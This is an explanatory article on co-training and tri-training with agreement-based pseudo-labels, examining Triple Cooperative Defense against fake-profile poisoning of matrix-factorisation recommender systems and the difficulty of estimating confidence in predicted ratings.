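# Co-training with agreement-based pseudo-labels as a defence against poisoned data

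## Pseudo-labels, co-training and poisoned ratings

Co-training with agreement-based pseudo-labels is a way of training machine-learning models when some of the training data may come from an attacker. Several models learn the same task. When two of them make the same prediction for an unlabelled example, that prediction becomes a training label for a third model. The technique grew out of research on learning from few labels, which did not involve attackers. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to protect recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products, from fake user accounts created to skew the suggestions.

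### Labels that a model makes for itself

A labelled example pairs an input with its answer, such as a web page with the note that it is a course home page, or a user and a film with the score the user gave. An unlabelled example is the input alone. Labelling usually takes human work, while collecting raw inputs often takes almost none, so most collections have far more unlabelled examples than labelled ones. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) gives 1 to 10% as a typical labelled share. Semi-supervised learning methods try to make use of the unlabelled examples as well.

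One such method is pseudo-labelling, in which a model fills in the missing labels and training then treats them as true. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger et al., 2024) defines a pseudo-label as a list of probabilities, one for each class, so a photograph might get 0.1 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for fox. Most methods keep only the most probable class and would therefore add this photograph to the training set as a dog. Lee (2013), who first used pseudo-labels in deep learning, gave them no weight at the start of training and raised the weight gradually, because too much disturbs what the model learns from the true labels.

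In self-training, a model labels data for itself and trains on it. Ruder and Plank (2018) describe the standard loop in *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*. The model learns from the labelled examples and predicts a class for every unlabelled one. If the probability of the top class exceeds a set threshold, the example is added to the labelled set with that class as its label. The model then trains again on the larger set, and the loop repeats until no prediction exceeds the threshold. The main weakness is that the model cannot correct its own mistakes. When it gives a wrong class a high probability, it trains on that label and becomes more likely to repeat the error.

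### Co-training: two views of a web page

A second model can help if it draws on different evidence. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) builds its method on this idea, using the classification of university web pages as its example. Each page has two views, where a view is a set of features that describes every example and could be enough on its own to predict the label. One view is the words on the page, and the other is the words in links to it from other pages. The phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a faculty member. A link that reads "my advisor" suggests the same, and someone other than the page's author usually wrote it.

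Co-training trains one classifier on each view of the data and lets each label data for the other. Blum and Mitchell collected 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, of which 22% were course home pages, and set aside 263 for testing. They kept the labels of only 12 of the remaining pages, three course pages and nine others. In each round, each classifier labelled four pages from a pool of 75 unlabelled ones: the page it most confidently classed as a course page and the three it most confidently classed as something else. Those pages joined a shared training set, new pages refilled the pool, and both classifiers trained again. Thirty rounds added at most 240 pseudo-labelled pages to the 12 originally labelled ones.

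Averaged over five random splits of the data, the error of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. (Answering "not a course page" every time gives an error of 22%.) The classifier that used the words on the page improved from 12.9% to 6.2%, while the one that used link text improved only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. This was one dataset and one task, and Blum and Mitchell themselves called for more experiments. Co-training can help because a page with odd wording may have a link to it that reads "course home page". The link classifier can then label the page, which gives the page classifier a training example that it could not have labelled itself. Blum and Mitchell's proof that this works requires the two views to be independent of each other among pages of the same class, which is a strong assumption for real data.

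Agreement plays no part in that loop, since one confident classifier is enough to create a label.

### Tri-training: three models and no views

Most data does not split into the two views that co-training requires. *Tri-training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) drops this requirement by training three classifiers on separate bootstrap samples of the same labelled set. Each sample is the same size as the labelled set and is drawn at random with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The three classifiers therefore start out somewhat different. When two of them give an unlabelled example the same label, the third is trained on the example with that label. The final prediction is a vote among the three.

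This approach appealed to Zhou and Li because it doesn't require measuring how confident any single classifier is. To judge how far to trust an agreeing pair, they calculate its error rate on the labelled examples where the two agree. If two classifiers agree on 200 labelled examples and are wrong on 10, the estimated error is 5%, and that figure limits how many pseudo-labels the third classifier may take on. Each round also starts by returning the previous round's pseudo-labelled examples to the unlabelled pile. Both precautions make sense when the original labels are honest, but the error estimate treats those labels as true, so it becomes unreliable once an attacker has written some of them.

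Zhou and Li also pointed out that tri-training can break down even without an attacker. If all three classifiers are identical, the two that agree only give the third the label it would have predicted anyway, and tri-training reduces to self-training. Agreement is therefore useful only to the extent that the models get different examples wrong, a property called diversity. Some later systems get diversity by combining different types of model, and they also require high confidence. For example, the medical-device risk classifier in *Toward Automated Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) accepts a pseudo-label only if a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a random forest all predict the same class with an average confidence above 0.95.

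### Predicting ratings from a nearly empty table

The recommenders discussed here learn from a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a score, usually 1 to 5, wherever a user has rated an item. Collaborative filtering predicts the missing scores from the existing ones, assuming that people who agreed before will agree again. The table is nearly always sparse. MovieLens-100K, a standard research dataset, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, so about 94% of its cells are empty. In FilmTrust, another research dataset, 98% are empty.

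Matrix factorisation is the classic way to fill the gaps. Each user and each item gets a vector, a short list of numbers, and the predicted rating is the product of the two: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up. Training adjusts all the vectors until the products come as close as possible to the known ratings. Take vectors of two numbers. Ana's is (2, 0) and film A's is (2.5, 0.5), so the predicted rating is 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 5. The same sum for three users and three films gives this table:

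| User | Film A (2.5, 0.5) | Film B (0.5, 2) | Film T (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 0) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben (0, 2) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara (1, 1) | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Suppose Ana and Ben actually gave these ratings, while Cara has seen none of the three films and her vector comes from her ratings of other films. The system would recommend film A to her and rank film T last.

Real vectors are longer. Wang, Lian and colleagues use 128 numbers for each user, but the average FilmTrust user has supplied only about 39 ratings from which to estimate them. With so little data, a few well-chosen extra ratings can move a vector a long way.

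### Fake profiles

Anyone who can open an account can add ratings to the table. A poisoning attack adds or alters training data to change what a model learns. Against recommenders, it usually takes the form of fake profiles, which are invented accounts with ratings chosen to mislead the system. The target item is the one the attacker wants recommended to more users.

Suppose an attacker targets film T, which only Ana and Ben have rated. The attacker opens two accounts, and each gives film A a 5 and film B a 1, as Ana did, so training assigns both accounts Ana's vector, (2, 0). Each account then gives T a 5. Three users with the vector (2, 0) have now given T scores of 2, 5 and 5, and the closest fit to all three is their average, 4. If the user vectors do not change, T's vector moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The predicted rating of T rises from 2 to 4 for everybody with Ana's tastes and from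 2 to 3 for Cara, for whom T now ties with film A. The prediction for Ben, whose tastes the fake accounts did not copy, stays the same.

Real attacks refine this method. In the simplest, fake users also rate randomly chosen other items to look like ordinary users. Later attacks optimise the whole fake profile against a copy of the recommender, or use a generative network to imitate real accounts. Experimenters often let the attacker control 1% as many accounts as there are real users, and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes even that as a considerable expense for a real attacker. One attack in the survey needs only a single fake user. New attacks, such as *IndirectAD* (2025), keep appearing.

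In *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) list three aims of poisoning attacks. A push attack promotes an item, a nuke attack demotes one, and random vandalism combines the two to make recommendations so bad that users abandon the system. They study push attacks because, they argue, an attacker can also demote an item by promoting others until it drops off users' lists. As a real example, they cite Amazon, which found in 2002, after a complaint, that malicious users had caused an unrelated book to be recommended alongside a Christian classic.

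### Deleting suspects and toughening the model

One older family of defences looks for fake profiles and deletes them before training. Some detectors learn from known fakes, and others cluster the accounts and remove groups that look abnormal. Real people can also have strange tastes, so detectors may mistake them for fakes. Suppose that 28 fakes are added to MovieLens-100K's 943 users, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real users. It deletes about 25 fakes and 47 real people. A stricter detector catches more fakes but also deletes more real people, which removes ratings from a table that is already nearly empty. Detectors also depend on assumptions about what fakes look like, and an attacker who learns those assumptions can build profiles that don't fit them.

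Adversarial training changes how the model is trained and leaves the data unchanged. At each step it shifts the user and item vectors slightly in the direction that most damages the predictions, then trains the model to predict well despite the shift. It minimises L(Θ) + λL(Θ + Δ), where Θ stands for all the vectors, L for the prediction error, λ for the weight on the second term, and Δ for the most harmful shift whose size stays below a limit ε. A larger ε gives more protection but makes recommendations less accurate for everyone.

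That drawback may be avoidable. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, found that an attack reaches only a minority of users. The users whose ratings the model fits most closely are the most likely to be affected, because the model also learns the false links that the attacker planted. They shifted those users' vectors more and the others' less. On average this cut the success ratio of attacks by 21.53% and improved the recommendations by 12.36% over the undefended model. Wang, Wu and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that shifting vectors is a poor substitute for adding fake rows to the data, and that training against shifted vectors may not protect well against fake rows.

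### Adding ratings instead

Wang, Lian and colleagues start from the fact that most of the table is empty. If a recommender is easy to mislead because it has so few honest ratings, more ratings should make it steadier. If eight people with Ana's tastes had given film T a 2, the same two fakes would have raised its predicted rating for such people to only 2.6, instead of 4. Nobody is going to collect those extra ratings, so the defence generates them. Three recommenders train together, and where two of them predict the same score for an empty cell, the third learns from that score as if a user had entered it. The defence removes no accounts and leaves the design of each model unchanged.

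A predicted score of 4 comes with no estimate of how likely it is to be right, so the method has to rely on agreement between models. How reliable agreement is depends on whether the models make the same errors. Suppose two recommenders each predict the correct score on a five-point scale 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong scores, both are right in 64% of cases and both pick the same wrong score in only 1%, so a score they agree on is correct more than 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every score but are still right only 80% of the time. Kage and colleagues describe methods with several models as resting on the hope that each will fail independently.

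Fake profiles directly threaten that hope. In the 2022 scheme, all three recommenders start from the same table, which includes the fakes. Two models trained on the attacker's accounts may well both predict a 4 for film T for somebody with Ana's tastes, and the third model is then trained on that 4 as a genuine user's rating.

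## Why a predicted rating carries no measure of confidence

Pseudo-labelling needs a way to separate good predictions from bad ones, and a classifier already provides one in its class probabilities. The classifier's last step turns a raw score z for each class into a probability, exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. The thresholds used in self-training rely on these probabilities and work as intended only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of predictions given a probability of 0.9 are correct.

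A matrix factorisation model has no step that produces a measure of confidence. Training minimises the sum of (r − p·q)² + λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²) over the known ratings r, where p and q are the user's and the item's vectors and the λ term keeps the vectors short. The model's only output is the predicted rating, p·q. Wang, Lian and colleagues write that "the predicted value is the rating, not the confidence", so their defence uses agreement between models instead.

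Squared error also pulls the prediction towards an average, which hides how much the possible ratings differ. Suppose people with a certain taste always give film X a 4, while three quarters of them give film Y a 5 and the rest give it a 1. The best prediction under squared error is 4.0 for both films, even though none of these people give film Y a 4.

### The same 4.0 from 300 ratings and from 3

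A predicted rating also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose Cara, from the earlier example, had rated only film A, whose vector is (2.5, 0.5), and had given it a 3. The user vectors (1, 1) and (0.8, 2) both reproduce that rating exactly, but for film B, whose vector is (0.5, 2), the first predicts 2.5 and the second predicts 4.4. Training picks one vector, favouring short ones, and the output doesn't show that another would have fitted the data equally well. Each user vector has 128 numbers, so three ratings leave it almost entirely undetermined and 300 ratings narrow it down much more, but a prediction of 4.0 looks the same in both cases.

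Probabilistic matrix factorisation adds a spread to the predicted ratings, but it is one spread for the whole table. The model treats each rating as a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean p·q and variance σ². The logarithm of the probability of a rating r is then −(r − p·q)²/2σ² plus a term that doesn't depend on the vectors. With the same σ for every user and item, maximising this quantity is the same as minimising the squared error, so the vectors come out as before. If σ = 1, the chance that the true rating lies within half a star of a predicted 4.0 is 38%, whether the user has rated 300 films or 3. Coscrato and Bridge (2023), in *Estimating and Evaluating the Uncertainty of Rating Predictions and Top-n Recommendations*, reject the model as an uncertainty estimator for this reason.

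### Empty cells and inconsistent people

One could try to measure confidence from outside by hiding some known ratings, predicting them and recording the errors, but those errors only cover cells that users chose to fill. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, point out that people do not pick the items they rate at random, and that the choice itself reveals preferences. Someone who dislikes horror films mostly leaves them unrated, so the low scores they would have given are missing from the table. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto, *Collaborative Filtering, Missing Data, and Ranking*, conclude that error on held-out ratings is a poor estimate of error over the complete table. Steck (2011), in *Item Popularity and Recommendation Accuracy*, also notes that accuracy tends to fall for less popular items. These items have the most empty cells, which are the cells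 that pseudo-labels fill.

Users also rate the same item inconsistently. In an experiment in which users rated the same film trailers several times, only 27% were consistent, and 49% gave three or more different scores to the same trailer. No model can predict which of those scores a person will enter on a given occasion. Coscrato and Bridge call this randomness in the data aleatoric uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More ratings reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so even an ideal confidence estimate would often show a fair chance of error.

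### Ways to estimate confidence anyway

The simplest estimate of confidence is the number of ratings an item has, with more ratings meaning more confidence. Another is the variance of those ratings, since items that people disagree about are harder to predict. Both take little computation, but they give every user the same confidence for a given item and don't depend on the model that made the prediction. Some systems therefore combine the item's count with the user's, for instance by multiplying them. Coscrato and Bridge point to two co-training recommenders, from 2014 and 2018, that use such combinations. The later one, CoRec, adds one model's most confident predictions to another's training set. CoRec therefore used co-training with a confidence measure for ratings four years before Triple Cooperative Defense.

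A second approach measures how much the predictions of several models differ. *Estimating Confidence of Individual Rating Predictions in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Mazurowski, 2013) compared six estimators, one of which trains several models on random subsets of the ratings and takes the standard deviation of their predictions. If five models predict 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.0, the prediction is stable, but if they predict 2.5, 4.8, 4.0, 3.2 and 5.0, it depends heavily on which ratings were sampled. Coscrato and Bridge added a variant in which every model is trained on all the ratings and only the random starting values of the vectors differ. Both methods require more computation as the number of models grows.

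Other methods change what the model predicts. Koren and Sill (2011), in *OrdRec*, treat the scores as ordered categories and predict a probability for each. The model first computes a score y = p·q, as before. It also learns four increasing thresholds t₁ to t₄ for each user, and sets the probability of a rating of s or lower to 1/(1 + exp(y − t_s)). Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each single rating. Consider two users:

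| User | Thresholds | Score y | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 3.0 | 1.36 |
| Second | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 7.5 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.66 |

The model predicts a rating of 3.0 for both users, but it gives that score a probability of only 24% for the first user and 64% for the second. Including the probabilities adds four numbers per user.

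Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions*, object that OrdRec cannot easily represent uncertainty about a particular pairing of user and film, because it learns its thresholds per user. They use a beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and here has a mean μ and a concentration ν. The angle between the user and item vectors sets the mean, μ = ½ + ½cos(p, q), and the length of their sum sets the concentration, ν = ‖p + q‖. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1). To get ratings, the method stretches the interval over the rating scale and cuts it into one bin per score. On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 0.75 corresponds to 4 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.87 stars when ν = 3 and 0.31 when ν = 30. The same two vectors therefore determine both the prediction and the confidence, apart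 from some correction terms for each user and item.

An error model predicts how large a recommender's errors will be, without changing the recommender. The procedure splits the known ratings into parts, predicts each part with a recommender trained on the others, and records the size of every error. The error model then learns to predict those sizes. Coscrato and Bridge's simplest version gives each user and each item a number and adds the user's number to the item's, so a hard-to-predict user and a divisive film together produce a high expected error.

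*Semi-Supervised Regression with Co-Training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) addresses this problem for regression, the prediction of numbers, which generally lacks class probabilities. Its method, COREG, uses two nearest-neighbour regressors, which predict the average value of the most similar labelled examples and differ in how they measure similarity. To judge a candidate pseudo-label, a regressor adds it to its training data and checks whether its predictions for the closest labelled examples improve. The score is the sum over those neighbours of (y − h)² − (y − h′)², where y is the true value, h the prediction before the addition and h′ the prediction after it. Suppose three neighbours have true values 4, 4 and 5, and the predictions move from 3, 4 and 4 to 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The squared error falls from 2 to 0.5, so the candidate is a good one, with a score of 1.5. The regressor passes its highest-scoring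 candidate to the other regressor if the score is positive. COREG improved the estimates in Zhou and Li's experiments, but those were ordinary regression problems with a feature list for each example. In a ratings table, similarity can be based only on other ratings, and every check requires new predictions.

### How well the estimates find errors

Coscrato and Bridge ran the broadest comparison, using two film datasets, MovieLens with 25 million ratings and Netflix with 100 million. They took 10,000 users, held out the most recent 20% of each user's ratings, and tested whether predictions with higher uncertainty had larger errors. The table below gives two measures for seven estimators. Correlation measures the linear relation between uncertainty and the size of the error, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. AUC is the chance that a prediction wrong by more than one star gets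 a higher uncertainty than a prediction within one star, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Estimator | Correlation, MovieLens | Correlation, Netflix | AUC, MovieLens | AUC, Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings for the item | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Variance of the item's ratings | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Spread of 5 models, different starting values | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
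| Spread of 5 models, different 80% samples | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian with a variance per user and item | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| OrdRec | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Error model, one number per user and item | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The third row matters most for Triple Cooperative Defense, whose three recommenders start from one shared table and so form much the same kind of ensemble. The spread of such an ensemble's predictions was almost useless for finding large errors, so it gave no usable measure of confidence. Raising the number of models to 10 or 20 gave similar results. Averaging the models' predictions did improve accuracy, with a typical error of 0.829 stars on MovieLens against 0.840 for a single model.

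Coscrato and Bridge also found that this spread grew with the number of ratings an item had (a rank correlation of 0.59 on MovieLens and 0.44 on Netflix), whereas a measure of uncertainty should shrink as ratings accumulate. A likely reason is that the vector for an item with very few ratings barely moves from its starting point, which is close to zero in every model, so all the models give the item nearly the same poor prediction. If so, such models could often agree on the items for which they have the least data. The comparison with the defence is not exact, because the defence checks whether two models give the same rounded score, and its models diverge further as they train on different pseudo-labels. But the finding is a reason to test agreement as a confidence measure before relying on it.

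The better estimators do provide a useful signal. An AUC of 0.70 is well above chance, and the error model that reached it needs only one extra number per user and item, plus the training runs that collect the errors. Knyazev and Oosterhuis report a similar level for learned beta distributions on MovieLens with 10 million ratings, with no loss of accuracy. The correlation between predicted variance and error was 0.33, against 0.18 for the better version of OrdRec and 0.08 for the Gaussian with its own variance for each user and item. They also simulated a service that may notify only 1,000 users about one film each. With beta distributions, 94.9% of those users had given the film at least 4.5 stars, compared with 88.9% for plain matrix factorisation. A correlation of 0.33 is modest, however, and explains only about 11% of the variation in the size of the errors. The two studies used different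 versions of MovieLens and split the data differently, so their correlations cannot be used to rank the beta method against the error model.

An estimator that scores well over all predictions may not do well on the recommendations at the top of a user's list. Coscrato and Bridge's error model was among the worst at telling successful recommendations from failures within a user's top ten. The Gaussian with its own variance for each user and item, weak in the table above, did best at this on Netflix, and they considered it the most promising estimator overall. They tested only on film data with a single split, but the mismatch appeared on both datasets. This matters for defences against push attacks because an attacker needs the target item to reach the top of the list, where the error model is least reliable.

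Later work mostly estimates uncertainty for outputs other than individual ratings. *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of a whole ranked list and finds that this estimate, which needs no new feedback, tracks the quality of the recommendations, but a reliable list can still contain an unreliable rating. According to *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), systems built on language models now use uncertainty to reorder recommendations and as a training signal. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) does use ratings, training a classifier on MovieLens to give a probability for each rating from 1 to 5. Recommending a film rated y gains y − 3 points, so a film rated 1 loses two points. Acting directly on the classifier's probabilities gave the highest average but often recommended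 films that users rated 1 or 2. Conformal prediction, which uses held-out ratings to build a set of ratings that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, gave better worst-case results. That frequency holds only when the new cases resemble the held-out ones, and both selective rating and poisoning can make them differ.

Wang, Lian and colleagues are therefore right that ordinary matrix factorisation outputs no measure of confidence, but that is not a strong enough reason to do without one. Several methods estimate confidence for ratings, though they take extra work and their estimates are far from precise. Agreement also takes extra work, since training three recommenders requires about three times as much computation as training one, whereas OrdRec or a beta distribution needs only one model. In the 2024 version of the work, Wang, Wu and colleagues describe the number of models as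 a compromise between reliability and computation.

### Fake ratings as evidence

All these estimators learn from the ratings table, and an attacker can write to it. Take a film in MovieLens-100K with four honest ratings, 1, 2, 4 and 5. Wang, Lian and colleagues draw some of their target items from films with fewer than five ratings, and in their experiments the attacker adds 3% as many accounts as there are real users, which makes 28 here. If every fake account gives the film a 5 and the model simply predicts the film's average, the figures change as follows:

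| Quantity | Four honest ratings | With 28 fake ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 4 | 32 |
| Predicted rating | 3.0 | 4.75 |
| Variance of the ratings | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Average error over all recorded ratings | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Average error for the four honest users | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The first, third and fourth rows make the prediction look much more trustworthy, but it has become worse for real people. The attack doesn't always improve every measure. If the honest ratings had been 2, 2, 3 and 3, the fakes would have raised the variance from 0.25 to 0.71, and an estimator based on variance would have assigned lower confidence. Fake ratings can only increase the number of ratings, but here they increase it from 4 to 32, while the average film in this dataset has about 59. A rule that accepted only popular films would therefore still exclude the target.

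Estimators that predict a distribution have a different weakness, because they can be more confident about an item just because its predicted rating is high. On a scale from 1 to 5, a distribution with mean m cannot have a variance above (5 − m)(m − 1), so the standard deviation can be as large as 2 at a mean of 3 but cannot exceed 0.62 at a mean of 4.9. Coscrato and Bridge criticise OrdRec for this, since recommended items sit near the top of the scale and so look certain almost by construction. Knyazev and Oosterhuis found that OrdRec, the Gaussian model and their own model were all more confident about higher ratings. A push attack raises the predicted rating, so it would tend to raise the confidence too.

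The spread of predictions across resampled models also offers little protection, because a random 80% of the ratings still contains about 22 of the 28 fakes. COREG's check fails when the neighbours are fake. In the earlier example, Ana had given film T a 2 and two fake accounts with her tastes had each given it a 5, so the prediction was their average, 4. Adding an honest pseudo-label of 2 moves the average to 3.5 and raises the squared error on the three recorded ratings from 6 to 6.75. Adding a 4 leaves the error at 6, so the label that the attacker caused does better on the check than the honest one. These calculations use a much simpler predictor than a real recommender, and neither Coscrato and Bridge nor Knyazev and Oosterhuis tested their estimators under attack.

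Coscrato's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Recommender Systems*, distinguishes prediction uncertainty, the expected error of a model's output, from label uncertainty, the chance that a rating used in training is wrong. Every estimator in the comparison above measures prediction uncertainty but not label uncertainty.

Even without an attacker, nothing guarantees that choosing confident examples for pseudo-labelling works better than choosing random ones, and it may work no better if the confidence is unreliable, as Wang and Zhou (2017) point out in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*. They therefore treat random choice as the worst case in their analysis. Under poisoning, choosing by confidence could be worse than choosing at random. If an attacker promotes 5 of the 1,682 films in MovieLens-100K, cells for those films make up about 0.3% of a random selection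 of cells from the table. A confidence measure inflated by the attacker's fake data could select them far more often.

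## How three recommenders label ratings for one another

Triple Cooperative Defense trains three matrix factorisation models for 40 epochs (passes through the training data). In the first few epochs, each model learns only from the recorded ratings. In every later epoch, each model also learns from the scores that the other two agree on.

Wang, Lian and colleagues call the set of recorded ratings D_L and the set of empty cells D_U. An entry in D_L is a triple (u, i, r), meaning that user u gave item i the score r, and an entry in D_U is a pair (u, i). The models are h₀, h₁ and h₂, and h₀(u, i) is the score that h₀ predicts for that pair. A function Π turns a predicted score such as 3.7 into a rating that a user could enter, such as 4. The algorithm has these steps:

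1. Train all three models on D_L for a few epochs (pre-training).
2. Start a new training set for h₀ that contains only D_L.
3. For every empty cell (u, i), compare Π(h₁(u, i)) with Π(h₂(u, i)). If they match, add the cell to the new training set with the matching value as its rating.
4. Train h₀ on this set.
5. Do the same for h₁, with labels from h₂ and h₀, and then for h₂, with labels from h₀ and h₁.
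6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the 40 epochs are over, then use any one of the models to make recommendations.

Step 2 discards the previous epoch's labels, so a wrong label lasts only as long as two models keep agreeing on it. The table below applies the rule to four empty cells, ignoring the small changes in the models between steps.

| Cell | h₀ | h₁ | h₂ | Label for h₀ | Label for h₁ | Label for h₂ |
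|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3 | none | none |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 | none | none | 4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | none | none | none |

When all three models agree on a cell, each gets a label that mostly repeats what it already predicts. When only two agree, the third gets a label that pulls it towards them, and when none agree, no model gets a label. The two-model case is how agreement corrects mistakes, but if two models have absorbed an attack and the third has not, the third learns the attack from their labels. *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*, by Ruder and Plank, describes a variant of tri-training that keeps only the labels with which the third model disagrees, so that easy cases don't dominate the training set, whereas Triple Cooperative Defense also keeps the labels with which the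 third model agrees.

The scheme closely resembles Zhou and Li's tri-training but leaves out three things. The models don't start from different samples of the data, no estimated error rate limits the number of labels, and the models don't vote at the end. Without a vote, recommendations are as fast as with a single model. In their extended version, Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend with h₀ by default.

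### Settings for the three datasets

The length of pre-training differs between the datasets, as does the share of agreed labels that the models use:

| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings | Empty cells | Pre-training epochs | Epochs with labels | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 796 | 2,011 | 30,880 | 1.57 million | 1 | 39 | all |
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | 1.49 million | 4 | 36 | all |
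| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 21.4 million | 2 | 38 | a random 20% |

Pre-training is short. The models update their vectors after every 2,048 ratings, so they make roughly 900 updates on MovieLens-1M, 180 on MovieLens-100K and 14 on FilmTrust, where they then start labelling 1.57 million cells. Once labelling starts, a pseudo-label counts as much as a real rating, whereas Lee raised the weight of pseudo-labels gradually from zero. In their parameter tests, Wang, Lian and colleagues vary the attacker's knowledge and the share of labels used, but not the length of pre-training.

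The two versions describe the type of data inconsistently. Recommender researchers distinguish explicit feedback, such as a score a user gives, from implicit feedback, such as clicks or purchases. Wang, Lian and colleagues write in their introduction that they focus on explicit feedback, but then introduce the method as one for an "implicit recommendation system". Wang, Wu and colleagues use only the implicit description. All the data in the table are ratings from 1 to 5, which are explicit feedback, and the agreement rule needs such scores to compare.

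### Rounding

Predicted scores have many decimal places, so two models almost never predict exactly the same number. Wang, Lian and colleagues therefore first apply a function, Π, to "project continuous scores onto reasonable discrete scores". They don't define Π further, but it probably rounds each score to the nearest permitted rating.

Rounding can separate close predictions and match more distant ones. Predictions of 3.49 and 3.51 are only 0.02 apart, but they round to 3 and 4, so the cell gets no label. Predictions of 2.51 and 3.49 are 0.98 apart, but both round to 3, so the cell gets a label. If predictions are spread evenly between whole numbers, two models that always differ by 0.2 round to the same rating in 80% of cells, and two that always differ by 0.5 do so in half.

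An attack that raises both models' predictions from 2.6 to 3.4 leaves the label at 3, while a smaller rise from 3.4 to 3.6 changes it to 4. The problem is worse at the top of the scale, because the product of two vectors has no upper limit. One model can predict 4.6 and another 6.2, and if Π turns everything above 4.5 into a 5, the two agree, even though they are further apart than any two predictions that round to 3. Push attacks drive predictions towards this end of the scale.

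*Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2019), an earlier paper, also trains three recommenders with agreed labels, but to correct for the fact that people choose which items they rate, not to defend against an attacker. Two of the models make the labels. If their predictions for a cell differ by at most ε, which Saito tuned between 0.001 and 1, the first model's unrounded prediction becomes the label. With ε = 0.1, the rule accepts predictions of 3.49 and 3.51 but rejects 2.51 and 3.49. After pre-training, the third model learns only from these labels and makes the final predictions. In Triple Cooperative Defense, by contrast, every model also trains on the recorded ratings, including the fake ones, in every epoch.

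### Agreement by chance

Two models can agree often by chance, without having learned anything about the user. Suppose each model's rounded predictions are 4 in 60% of cells, 3 in 30% and 5 in 10%, and the two models' predictions are independent. They then agree on 46% of cells (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46). Of the labels they agree on, 78% are 4s, compared with 60% of each model's predictions, because chance agreement is most likely on the most common score.

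Real ratings are more spread out. RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 100k Details* gives the shares of scores 1 to 5 as about 6%, 11%, 27%, 34% and 21%, so two ratings drawn at random match about 25% of the time. Predictions usually match more often, because training on squared error pulls them towards the average. The problem would be worse with implicit feedback. Users have rated about 6% of the possible user-movie pairs in MovieLens-100K, so two unrelated models that labelled pairs "rated" or "not rated" in those proportions would agree 88% of the time.

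A third model with the same distribution of predicted ratings would match the first two in 24% of all cells, which is 53% of the cells on which the first two agree. More than half of the labels would therefore match what the third model already predicts. The share is probably higher for real models, because they learn from the same ratings and so resemble each other more than unrelated models do.

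Such labels might still weaken a push attack. If the fake ratings raise film T's predicted score towards 5 and the agreed labels for its empty cells are mostly 4s, training on the labels lowers the score again. The labels would then protect the system by pulling every film towards a typical score, even if they were wrong for individual users.

### Diluting the fake ratings

One of the two main reasons Wang, Lian and colleagues give for why the method should work is that the extra ratings make up for the sparse table. In their experiments on MovieLens-100K, the attacker's 28 accounts each enter about 106 ratings, the average for a real user, which adds 2,968 fake ratings, or 2.9% of the total. If half of the 1.49 million empty cells receive a label, the training set grows to about 846,000 entries and the fake share falls to 0.35%.

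The effect on a single film can be larger still. If a film has four honest ratings and 28 fake ones, 88% of its ratings are fake. If half of the other 939 users receive a label for the film, the fake share falls to about 6%. But this dilution helps only if the labels differ from the rating the attacker wants. A thousand labels of 5 would strengthen an attack that aims to raise the film's rating.

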